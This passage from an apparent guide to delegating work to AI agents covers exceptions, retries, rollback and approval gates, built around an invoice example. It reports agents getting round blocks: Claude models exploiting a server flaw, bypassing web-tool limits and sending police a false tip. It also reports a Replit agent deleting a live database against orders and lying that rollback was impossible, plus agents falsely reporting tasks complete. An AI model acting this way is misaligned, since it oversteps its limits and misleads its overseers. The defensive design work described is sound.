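A success rate of 15.8% makes delegation hard to justify on cost alone. Suppose a client tries the agent first on a $200 project and hires the professional if the result is unacceptable. The client avoids the $200 fee in 15.8% of cases, an average saving of about $32, so delegation saves money only if the run and the check together cost less than that. The caps were far higher, although many runs presumably cost less than their cap. Delegation is easier to justify if the client can tell which projects suit the agent, or can use part of a failed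 attempt.

How long the work takes a person does not help in choosing those projects. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success did not fall on projects that take people longer, and if anything rose slightly. Agents could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some work that would take a person hours. Time horizons are therefore a poor guide outside software and similar fields. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents could take over whole jobs.

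### Why checking is expensive

An AI judge would make checks much cheaper, but the one in the table overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by 2.3. The Center for AI Safety had adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, and it still ranked the models well. It failed on the newer ones largely because checking a project takes skill. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge could discover this only by inspecting the 3D model in the right program.

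Replacing a person with an AI judge lowers the cost of each check but may also lower the share of errors caught. A department that measured this share on last year's agent can't assume it will be the same for a new one.

AI reviewers are more useful for improving work than for certifying it. In the same tests, a critic agent examined each result as a demanding client would, and the working agent revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this improved results but does not say by how much. The loop costs more and lowers the error rate, but someone still has to decide whether to accept the result.

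### When the price of a run hardly matters

Companies with working agents report a much better balance of costs. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in regular use or on trial in 2025. Teams that chose their models by testing said the cost of running them was negligible compared with the cost of the experts who would otherwise do the work, such as doctors and senior engineers, so they used the most capable models available.

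The interviews covered teams that had found work their agents could do, whereas the Remote Labor Index includes many projects on which agents fail. The teams were also commenting only on the price of a run. In the accompanying survey, 74% of deployed agents relied mainly on people to evaluate their work, and those people's time also costs money.

A more expensive model can save money if it makes fewer errors. In the invoice example with checks, lowering the error rate from 4% to 2% saves about 90 cents per invoice, so the department could pay up to $1.30 for a run instead of $0.40. If the error rate is already 0.2% without checks, errors cost only 40 cents per invoice, so even a perfect model would be worth no more than 80 cents a run. A high volume of tasks can also make commercial models too expensive. For this reason, one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed, which used an agent to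 maintain computer infrastructure, adapted an open model and ran it on chips the company already owned.

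## Exceptions: when work leaves the expected path

An exception is an event that takes the work off the path set out in its specification. The invoice agent may try to post an entry to the accounting system and get no response, or open a supplier's file and find a credit note instead of an invoice. Four kinds of exception need different handling.

| Kind | Invoice example | Sensible first response |
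|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | The accounting system doesn't answer | Try again, if repeating the call is safe |
| Case the rules do not cover | One invoice covers goods from two orders | Ask someone who can make a rule |
| Conflict between instructions | A manager wants every invoice paid by Friday, but one has no delivery record | Ask someone with authority over both instructions |
| Refusal or block | The payment system rejects a payment above the agent's limit | Stop and report it |

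An agent can easily confuse a fault with a block, because both reach the model as a failed tool call. "Payment failed" may mean that the bank's server is down, so another attempt makes sense, or that the agent isn't authorized to make the payment. The harness should pass the reason to the model and mark refusals as final.

Some exceptions produce no error message. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for handling agents' exceptions, collects examples from earlier research. A broken calculator tool returned wrong results without signalling a failure, and a photo service accepted an invalid link and reported success. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems of several agents, likewise found that failed runs often finish without a hard error signal. The accounts department therefore has to check results against the success criteria in the workflow contract, as well as watch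 for error messages.

### What changes when the worker can improvise

Researchers studied exceptions in business processes long before language models. In *Workflow Exception Patterns* (2006), Nick Russell, Wil van der Aalst and Arthur ter Hofstede listed five causes: a step fails, a deadline passes, a person or machine is unavailable, a signal arrives from outside, or the process breaks a constraint. The designer then decides what to do with the step itself, such as repeating it or giving it to someone else, whether the rest of the case continues, and whether to undo or offset what has already happened.

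Traditional workflow software carries out these decisions and gets stuck when no rule fits, which makes the problem easy to see. An agent can look for another route, so it rarely gets stuck. That is often useful, such as when a supplier sends a photo instead of a PDF, but it can also hide an exception. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that lacked documents and wrote their reports anyway, with explanations such as "treating the available records as the drafting basis". Similarly, an invoice agent without a delivery record could accept the supplier's own packing slip as proof of delivery, and the log would show a successful match.

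The contract therefore has to state which departures from the expected path the agent may handle alone. A reasonable rule would let the agent change how it reads or looks up information, but not what counts as evidence, whom it pays or how much it pays.

### Tracing a symptom to its cause

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 55 studies and listed 36 types of exception, sorted by where the problem lies, such as the goal, the agent's memory, a tool or another agent. They also marked whether each type arises while the agent reasons and plans, while it acts, or both. Half of the types can arise during reasoning or planning, though the symptom may appear only later. In one of their examples, an AI travel agent chose accommodation with a three-night minimum for a two-night trip. Retrying the booking would not help, because the mistake is in the plan.

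SHIELDA first classifies the exception and then picks a prepared handling pattern from a registry. Suppose the payment system rejects a payment because the order is already closed. The real mistake happened earlier, when the agent matched the invoice to the wrong one of two similar orders. A pattern for this case would have three parts:

- a local response: the agent searches for the order again, this time by item code
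- a change of flow: the run goes back to the matching step instead of repeating the payment
- a recovery of state: the harness reverses the accounting entry for the wrong order

If the new match also fails, SHIELDA escalates the invoice to a clerk. The three parts correspond closely to the three decisions in the 2006 patterns. SHIELDA adds a search for an error in the agent's reasoning that could have caused the visible fault.

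That search is also the hardest part to do reliably. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that finding the agent and the step responsible for a failure takes a lot of work. In *MAESTRO*, AI judges given identical information sometimes disagreed about the cause. Some of the 36 types also overlap. Malformed data from the agent, for instance, fits both "output validation failure" and "output handling exception", so a classifier could choose either, and the remedy would depend on which it chose.

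Zhou and colleagues tested SHIELDA in one case study, on AutoPR, an agent that proposes changes to software. With SHIELDA, the agent recovered from an exception that began as a reasoning error. This shows that the design can work, but one case can't establish a success rate or show whether SHIELDA does better than a few retries followed by a call to a person.

### When to try again

Retrying works well for brief faults. If a service fails at random on 20% of calls, three attempts will all fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if the service is down all afternoon, further attempts only cost money. The usual approach is to wait longer before each new attempt and give up after a fixed number. Only one layer of the software should retry, because if a tool, the harness and the agent each make three attempts, one failed posting can lead to 27 calls.

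Tomašev and colleagues use reversibility to decide whether to retry a failed sub-task or stop. This is a good default, but it is harder to apply when a reply is missing, because the action may have succeeded. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that even a search that finds no payment doesn't make a second attempt safe, since the first request may still be on its way. But an agent can safely repeat a request for an irreversible payment if the bank recognises and ignores the duplicate.

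For the invoice agent, these considerations lead to the following rules.

| What happened | Response |
|---|---|
| A lookup failed | Try up to three times, with growing pauses |
| A payment request got no reply, and the bank recognises repeats | Send it again with the same request number, before the number expires |
| A payment request got no reply, and the bank does not recognise repeats | Look for evidence and wait until the first request can no longer take effect; if doubt remains, hand the case to a clerk |
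| The payment system refused for lack of authority | Do not retry; hand the case to a clerk |

An agent can continue with independent tasks while one case is in doubt. Zhu and colleagues list this option alongside gathering evidence, waiting, retrying, offsetting an earlier step and calling an operator. These choices affect one another, because waiting for one reply can use up time that another task needs.

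Models choose poorly among these options without help. Zhu and colleagues gave two locally run models simulated tasks in which an action might have failed, succeeded or remained pending, while a checking program blocked unsafe actions. Given only the evidence, the models reached a confirmed, safe finish in 9 of 58 runs. When a planning program also recommended the next action, they did so in 30 of 58 runs and proposed about a third fewer actions.

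A company may not need a sophisticated planner for this. In a separate test without language models, the planner finished 28 of 37 tasks, and three simpler methods did just as well. Nobody has yet tested whether models would benefit equally from the simpler methods' advice. The planner also knew every way each simulated service could behave, which companies rarely do. Even so, 28 of the 58 runs with its advice ended without confirmed completion, so someone has to be available to take over such cases.

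### Common failures among several agents

Passing work between agents creates its own exceptions. The best-known classification is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST sorts 1,642 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks into 14 failure modes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of the three main groups, based on just over 200 runs.

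| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Ambiguous instructions, badly specified roles | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, drifting off the task | 36.9% |
| Verification | Stopping too early, approving a wrong result | 21.3% |

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports a similar division of 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%, but these numbers may come from MAST itself rather than a new count. It also finds that verification errors strongly predict failure, which is partly true by definition because approving a wrong result means the run has already failed.

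The shares suggest that a department should check its instructions and role descriptions before it looks for faults in the model. They don't measure how often agents fail, because they add up to 100% whether a system fails in 5% of runs or in half of them.

Shekkizhar and colleagues studied newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios in areas such as legal work, customer records and contract negotiations. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and had its own files. The researchers classified the failures into 20 modes. No agent in any run fetched a document or queried a source again to check another agent's factual claim.

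A single false report can stop a whole group, because other agents accept it and nobody tries again. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have retrieved pages with a script. Agents also dropped or loosened price ceilings and approval requirements when they passed work on. Lead agents often submitted the final result before other agents had replied, and this happened more in larger teams.

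The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures between organisations, so the results don't show how often a company's own sub-agents would fail in these ways. The remedies are simple enough to adopt anyway. If a sub-agent reports that no delivery record exists, a simple program can repeat the search before the main agent relies on the answer. The harness can also copy spending limits to each sub-agent, so that the limits don't depend on how the main agent words its instructions.

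*Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that failures within one fixed system often fall into a few recurring types. If so, a few weeks of a department's own logs may be more useful for writing rules than a general taxonomy.

### Agents that work around a block

Persistence helps an agent fix a program, but it becomes dangerous when the agent treats a refusal as another fault to fix. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude models doing this on real websites and servers. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to get past limits in their own web tool, and submitted sensitive forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude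 AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

The best-known case arose more from a gap in the rules than from a blocked step. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running a test that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description. The test's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". A list of permitted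 actions would have closed this gap, because it would have prohibited anything not listed.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's monitoring had missed the tip, but the website marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators. The form accepted the submission, so the agent encountered no error, and an alarm that responds only to errors would not have gone off.

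Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the cases came to light in a review of old transcripts that began in July. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Its report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often Claude behaves this way. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works, and it is changing its training. Rijo adds that the company's new tooling blocked every case in the report. This is encouraging, but tooling that blocks known cases may still miss unfamiliar ones.

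A more cautious way to handle a block is to end the run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person. If the harness only returned a refusal, the model could try to get around the block, for example by splitting a payment that is over its limit into smaller ones.

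Ending the run after every refusal would waste legitimate work, as giving up too early did in Xiao and colleagues' healthcare tests. If a system refuses an entry because the date is in the wrong format, the agent should correct it. The accounts department could therefore let the agent see the explanation and correct the call when the error is in how the call was written, but have the harness freeze the invoice and send it to a person if the system refuses because the agent lacks authority.

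### Running an exception queue

The cases that agents hand over go into an exception queue, where people settle them. A clerk who receives only "could not process invoice" has to repeat the agent's work. The agent should hand over:

- the question the clerk has to decide, with the relevant documents
- every change already made, such as an entry in the accounts
- any action whose outcome is unknown
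- where the agent looked for missing information and what it found
- the amount at stake and the date by which someone must decide

The harness should attach its own log, because the agent's account may be wrong. Shekkizhar and colleagues found reports that described documents as "not provided" when another agent held them and the lead agent had never contacted it. Without the logs, a reader could not tell such a mistake from deliberate deception.

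Each case also needs one named owner with the authority to settle it. In the invoice department, a price dispute could go to the buyer who placed the order, and suspected fraud to the finance manager. If all cases go to a shared inbox, everyone can assume somebody else is dealing with them. Once a person takes a case, the harness has to lock the agent out of that invoice, or the clerk and the agent may both pay it.

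The deadline for a decision should leave enough time to act on it. An invoice due on Friday, for example, may need an answer by Wednesday. Zhu and colleagues point out that an operator may not respond in time, so the department needs a rule for that case, and the rule should never treat silence as approval. The department could pass the case to a deputy on Wednesday and hold the payment if nobody decides. The supplier may charge a late fee, but that usually costs less than paying a fraudster.

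The queue also has to keep up with the agent. Suppose λ cases arrive per working day and one clerk can settle μ. If cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, a standard queueing model gives the average time from arrival to settlement as

1/(μ − λ)

The share of cases that take longer than t days is e^(−(μ − λ)t). In the invented department, 4,000 invoices a month come to 200 per working day. A clerk who needs 15 minutes per case can settle 32 in eight hours.

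| Invoices that become exceptions | Cases per day | Average time to settlement | Average number of open cases | Cases that take over a working day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 40 minutes | 1.7 | Almost none |
| 14% | 28 | 2 hours | 7 | 2% |
| 15% | 30 | 4 hours | 15 | 14% |

A rise in the exception rate from 14% to 15% doubles the average time and increases the share of late cases sevenfold. At 16%, cases arrive as fast as the clerk can settle them, and the expected delay has no limit. At 20%, the backlog grows by eight cases a day and reaches 160 after a month, which is a full week of work. The clerk therefore needs ample spare time on normal days. The department should measure its own exception rate before deciding how many clerks it needs, because a small error in the estimate can leave it with a growing queue instead of a short one.

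Agents can overload a queue even when the daily total is manageable. If the agent processes all 200 invoices before the clerk arrives and 20 become exceptions, the last one waits almost five hours. Sorting the queue by due date and amount keeps urgent cases from waiting behind trivial ones. Grouping cases by cause also helps. If 60 invoices fail because a supplier changed its invoice layout, one decision may settle them all.

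When the backlog passes a set level, the harness should stop the agent from starting more invoices of the affected type, because leaving them untouched is safer than leaving them half processed. The department could instead raise the price tolerance from 2% to 5% so that fewer cases reach the clerk. That is reasonable if the clerk's past decisions show that such differences are nearly always harmless, but a long queue doesn't show this.

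Adding staff may be the only lasting solution, and the right number depends on the work. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of "span of control" from management research, meaning the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They want organisations to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate. The queueing formula does not account for fatigue, since it treats the clerk's thirtieth decision of the day as being as careful as the first.

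## Undoing and completing half-finished work

An invoice agent asks the bank to pay a supplier $4,000, and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The request may never have reached the bank, the bank may have paid but the reply got lost, or the request may still be in a queue and take effect in ten minutes. The agent sees the same error in all three cases. If it sends the request again, the supplier may receive $8,000, and if it gives up, the supplier may receive nothing.

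### A request number the bank recognises

The usual solution is a unique request number, which programmers call an idempotency key. The harness creates the number, saves it and sends it with the payment request. The bank records the number when it accepts the request. If another request arrives with the same number, the bank makes no new payment and returns the result of the original one. The payment is now idempotent, meaning it has the same effect whether the harness requests it once or five times. The harness can therefore repeat the request until it gets a reply, and the supplier receives $4,000 in all three cases.

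Each payment needs one number that stays the same across attempts, and the harness has to save it before the first attempt so that a new run can find it after a crash. This number doesn't prevent a duplicate payment if a supplier sends the same invoice twice under different invoice numbers.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services for payments, email, support tickets and similar work. Over 25,930 runs, the test software introduced faults and recorded every action that took effect. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models nearly always checked for the action before repeating it, and they duplicated it in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again. In another test, the network delivered a single request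 twice without any error message. The duplicate rate was 74%, since the agents had no reason to suspect a problem.

Li then let every service accept request numbers and changed nothing else. The share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%, and agents attached a number in 98% of runs without being told to. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the number on the first attempt or invented a new one for the second, for example by adding "-retry1". None of the 432 repeats of delayed requests that reused the original number caused a duplicate. Having the harness assign the numbers is therefore safer than leaving this to the model.

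The department also can't rely on the agent to report a double payment. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete. A person or a simple script has to compare the agent's payments with the bank statement.

Request numbers prevent duplicates, but the agent still has to finish the rest of the job. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions and 39.0% when the test software introduced faults. On tasks the agents could complete without faults, they recovered in 42.8% of cases with simple retries and in 53.5% with idempotent actions. A department that has tested its agent only under normal conditions therefore knows little about how the agent will handle an outage.

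### When the bank offers no request number

Without a request number, the agent can search for the payment before trying again, but finding nothing doesn't make a second attempt safe. Li proves that searching can't remove this risk unless the agent knows how long a request can be in transit. Suppose the bank never got the request in one case, but in another the request will take effect later than the agent is willing to wait. Until the request takes effect, every search finds no payment in either case. An agent that eventually retries in the first case will therefore also retry in the second, and the supplier will be paid twice.

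If the maximum delay is short and known, waiting works well. When Li's delayed requests always took effect after 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking completed the action exactly once in 99% of runs. When the delay could be anything from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting was slow and still unreliable.

| Method | Runs with the action done exactly once | Average simulated time per run |
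|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Harness attaches request numbers | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Zhu and colleagues describe a general procedure for such cases. The software lists every state that fits the evidence, which for the missing reply would be "not paid", "paid" and "on its way". It allows an action only if the action is safe in every listed state, however unlikely, and treats the task as complete only if the goal has been met in all of them. It would not allow a second payment, which would be wrong if the first was already paid or on its way. It would always allow a search for the payment, but the search can shorten the list only if the bank makes certain promises. The department needs to know the longest time a request can take, how soon a search shows new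 payments, and whether a reply of "accepted" means that the payment is final.

In the simulated tasks described earlier, the planner and the simpler methods each finished 28 of 37, and success depended heavily on what the service offered. All of these methods succeeded in the four cases where the search was slow or the request was still on its way, but none succeeded in the three where the service offered no search. In one of those three, the action had gone through, but the software rightly left the case open because the evidence available to it didn't rule out the alternatives. The language models were far more prone to proposing unsafe actions. Without the planner's advice, they proposed 399 actions, and the checking program rejected 317 of them as unsafe.

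If the bank offers neither request numbers nor a reliable search, a clerk has to telephone the bank. In Li's results, when a service had no search function, the strongest models called a human operator in 87% of the runs where an action had gone through despite an error, and they duplicated 13% of the actions. When a search function existed, they relied on it and duplicated 28% to 31% of actions that were not idempotent. A search that lags can therefore do more harm than having none, and the harness should show the model how old the results may be.

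### Checkpoints and database transactions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run's state, such as the agent's conversation, plan and working files. After a crash, the harness loads the latest checkpoint and continues from there instead of starting over. But loading a checkpoint doesn't undo what the agent has done in other systems. If the harness saves a checkpoint at 10:00, the agent makes a payment at 10:05 and the computer crashes at 10:06, the restored agent has no record of the payment and will make it again.

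To prevent this, the harness can log each outside action before sending it and add the outcome afterwards, as *Agent libOS* does. If a crash leaves an action without a confirmed outcome, *Agent libOS* marks it "unknown" and doesn't repeat it automatically. It asks the outside service for a receipt only if the service supports such requests.

Database transactions offer a stronger guarantee. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. For instance, an accounting entry for a supplier's bill raises the company's expenses and its debt to the supplier by the same amount. If the system fails between the two changes, the database undoes the first, and other users never see the books out of balance.

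This works because one database controls both changes. The invoice agent's task involves an accounting system, a bank and an email server, which belong to different organisations. A method called two-phase commit can extend a transaction across several systems. Each system first guarantees that it can make its change, and a coordinator then signals all of them to go ahead. But email servers and most web services don't support this method. A long transaction can also block other users' work while it waits, which makes it impractical for an invoice that may wait two days for a clerk's answer.

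### Sagas and compensation

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga as an alternative for long-running work. A saga is a chain of small transactions T₁, T₂, …, each with its own compensating action C₁, C₂, …. If the chain fails after step k, the software carries out the compensating actions in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

The order in which an agent undoes steps matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the agent has created a supplier credit and then used it to reduce a payment, it has to deal with the payment before it cancels the credit.

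A reversal puts things back as they were, as when the agent deletes a draft that nobody has seen. Compensation, by contrast, is a new action that offsets the old one but leaves some of its effects in place, as when the agent recalls an email that someone has already read.

A refund doesn't return the bank's fees or make up for the days without the money, and the supplier may refuse to give one.

A compensating action can also fail halfway. If the connection drops during a refund request, the agent again can't tell whether the request went through, so compensating actions need request numbers too.

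A sensible rule for the invoice agent is to undo its work if something fails before the payment, and to complete the work if something fails after it. For example, if the bank has paid the right supplier the right amount and only the email fails, the agent should try the email again and leave the payment alone. If the payment itself turns out to be wrong, a person should handle it.

### Automatic compensation

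*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to language-model agents. A model plans the whole task in advance, and the system turns the plan into a program with a compensating action for each step. If a problem arises, the system runs compensating actions and plans again.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent choose its steps as it goes. Software around the agent logs every tool call. If a call fails, the software retries it when the fault looks temporary, then tries an alternative tool suggested by a model. If that also fails, it works backwards through the log and compensates for each completed call by running another that offsets it. It then reports what it has done to the agent, so the agent doesn't have to work out the recovery itself. Developers can specify which tool offsets which, such as "cancel flight" for "book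 flight", or let a model find the pairs.

The researchers ran each test task three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of the tasks included failures that the instructions did not mention. The table shows how many attempts succeeded.

| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail briefly | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
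| Schedule jobs on machines that fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book three flights when the third booking always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task, in which the agent had to cancel the first two bookings, is the purest test of compensation. When Perera and colleagues repeated it with the more capable GPT-5.4, every method, including RAC, failed all three attempts. Three attempts per task are too few to rank the methods. The comparison with *SagaLLM* is also uncertain because the researchers had to repair its published code, which did not run properly.

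Planning everything in advance can fail badly when events don't follow the plan. In an extra test without limits on tokens or planning rounds, *SagaLLM* used 5 million tokens and carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations on the task with permanent machine failures, then stopped without completing it. RAC usually used far fewer tokens, but on the flight task it used about twice as many as *SagaLLM*.

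RAC has two weaknesses that would matter for invoices. First, if it finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having changed nothing. That is correct for a tool that displays text but wrong for one that sends email, so RAC could cancel a payment and leave the supplier with an email announcing that payment. Second, RAC rolls back either everything or nothing, so if the email tool failed permanently, RAC would try to undo a correct payment.

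### Holding back outside effects

Staging avoids much of this repair work by delaying actions that affect the outside world. For example, when the agent calls an email tool, the software queues the email and tells the agent it is queued, so the agent can continue with its other steps. The software sends the email only after the whole plan has passed its checks. If a check fails, the software deletes the email before anyone outside sees it.

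*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles actions according to their type. It carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. It delays changes that it can hold back, such as writes to local files, and holds irreversible actions, such as emails and transfers, until the end. The system also waits for earlier work on the same records to finish, so that one agent doesn't act on information that another is about to change.

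The system was tested on 500 attempts to send an email that should not go out, for example because an earlier step had failed or a check had rejected the plan.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Restart from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not get its result by blocking everything. The last row of the table shows how much the results depend on the labels developers give their tools. Two other methods that delay irreversible actions did as well as Atomix, but needed more code for each tool.

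Staging handled ordinary faults only slightly better than restarting from a checkpoint. When each tool call in a set of shop customer-service tasks had a 30% chance of failing, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly and checkpoint restarts completed 16. The other methods, including sagas, completed at most two. Staging is therefore worth the overhead mainly where an action can't be undone.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also checks how the agent's steps fit together. It has the agent work on a separate copy of the files and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. Like Hossain and colleagues' monitor, it tracks where results came from. At the end it checks the changes, the messages and their origins together, then releases all the changes and messages or none. It can therefore stop a message to colleagues that summarises error logs containing a secret access key.

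Without protection, an agent carried out the harmful action in all 45 of Chen and colleagues' risky test workflows. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of them in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. This perfect score is less surprising because the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for. Cordon also restored the files correctly in all 15 trials in a separate rollback test, with a typical delay of about four milliseconds. A common reset command in Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, succeeded in none of the 15, mostly because it ignores files that Git isn't tracking. On ordinary tasks, agents did as well with Cordon as without it.

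Neither system can take back an action after releasing it, and both cover only the tools that pass through them. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that if a task ends with two irreversible actions, the software has to release one before the other. If the second keeps failing, the task remains half done, and software on the agent's side can't prevent this unless the outside services cooperate.

Tools for recovery are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". It found far more research on how agents store and retrieve information than on how to correct the consequences when that information is wrong.

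### Deleted files and a deleted database

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm by an agent, and the rest describe security attacks or weaknesses that could lead to harm. Among cases with a reported recovery outcome, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. These figures don't show how often agents destroy files, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a minor nuisance.

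The model's mistakes contributed to the damage in 168 of the reports, and failures in the harness contributed in 218. In 77 reports, the harness stopped its built-in editing tools from changing protected files, but the agent could still change them with an ordinary system command. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command but not what the command would do. Such a filter can block the standard delete command, but the agent can still delete the same file with a line of Python. Users had switched off approval requests in 80 cases, often because there were so many of them. Of the reports that describe how the agent reacted to the damage, 68% say it carried on as if nothing had happened.

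Git backups would have helped in only some of these cases. Git covers selected files in one project, while 42% of the harmful cases and demonstrated attacks affected files elsewhere on the computer. An agent can also delete Git's own records. Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a file system that keeps all of an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. It also saves a snapshot after each command. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes remained separate, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had to answer fewer questions. Restoring a snapshot cannot undo a password leak, so YoloFS asks the user before it gives an agent access to sensitive files.

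In the best-known loss of this kind, reported by the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an app he was building, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but when he tried one, it worked. His instruction was only text, as in the case of Yue's emails, and the agent had direct access to the live data. With a separate development database, the same command would have destroyed only test data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development and live databases. The agent's false statement about the rollback is a reason for delegators to learn and test how to restore their data before the agent starts work.

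### Putting the irreversible step last

These results suggest an order for the invoice agent's work. The agent first reads the invoice, matches it and drafts the accounting entry, the payment and the email. Nothing has left the company yet, so if a check fails, only the drafts have to be discarded. The software then checks all the drafts together, including whether the company has already paid the same order. After the drafts pass an approval gate, the harness sends the payment with its request number. When the bank has confirmed the payment, the harness makes the accounting entry final and sends the email.

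The email comes last because telling a supplier about a payment that never arrived causes a dispute, while paying one without sending a message is only a slight inconvenience to them. The harness should also release irreversible actions one at a time. If it sends forty payments in a single request and the connection drops, the bank may have made twenty of them. In Li's tests of such partly completed batches, agents without request numbers created duplicates in 25% of runs. If the harness sends one payment per request and waits for each confirmation, at most one payment is in doubt at any moment.

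This arrangement lets the department give the agent wide scope before the gate and narrow scope after it. The agent may try several ways to match a difficult invoice, since none of them affects anybody outside the department. But some work can't be arranged this way. An agent negotiating a late delivery with a supplier by email can't hold all its messages until the end, because it needs each reply before it can write the next message. For such tasks, the department has to limit what each message may promise, for example by letting the agent ask about delivery dates but not accept a new price.

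## Human approval and its limits

Before the invoice agent can make a payment, it must wait at an approval gate until a person or a reviewing program allows it to proceed. Payment is the step that is hardest to undo, so it matters a great deal that the reviewer reads the request and can tell a bad payment from a good one. In experiments from 2026, people approved many actions that they should have refused.

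### Forms of approval

| Form | What the person decides | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | Whether one tool call may run | A clerk allows or refuses every payment |
| A plan | Whether the agent may carry out a proposed series of steps | The clerk approves Thursday's payment list before the agent starts on it |
| Standing rule | In advance, whether a type of action always runs ("allow"), never runs ("never") or needs a decision each time ("ask") | Allow template emails, never change bank details, ask before paying |
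| Reviewing model | Nothing, unless the model hands the case over | A second AI model compares each call with the department's instructions |
| Interruption | When to stop or redirect an agent that is already working | The clerk notices emails going to the wrong supplier and halts the run |

Plan approval replaces many small questions with one larger one, which people seem to take more seriously. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of that difference must exist because a plan gives users more to disagree with, so it doesn't prove that people catch more dangers by reviewing plans.

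Interrupting an agent requires someone to be watching and a way to stop it that works without its cooperation. Yue's messages to her email agent did not provide such a stop. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 69% of software practitioners said they interrupt or redirect their agents, while 40% said they let them run with little monitoring. Some evidently do both, depending on the task.

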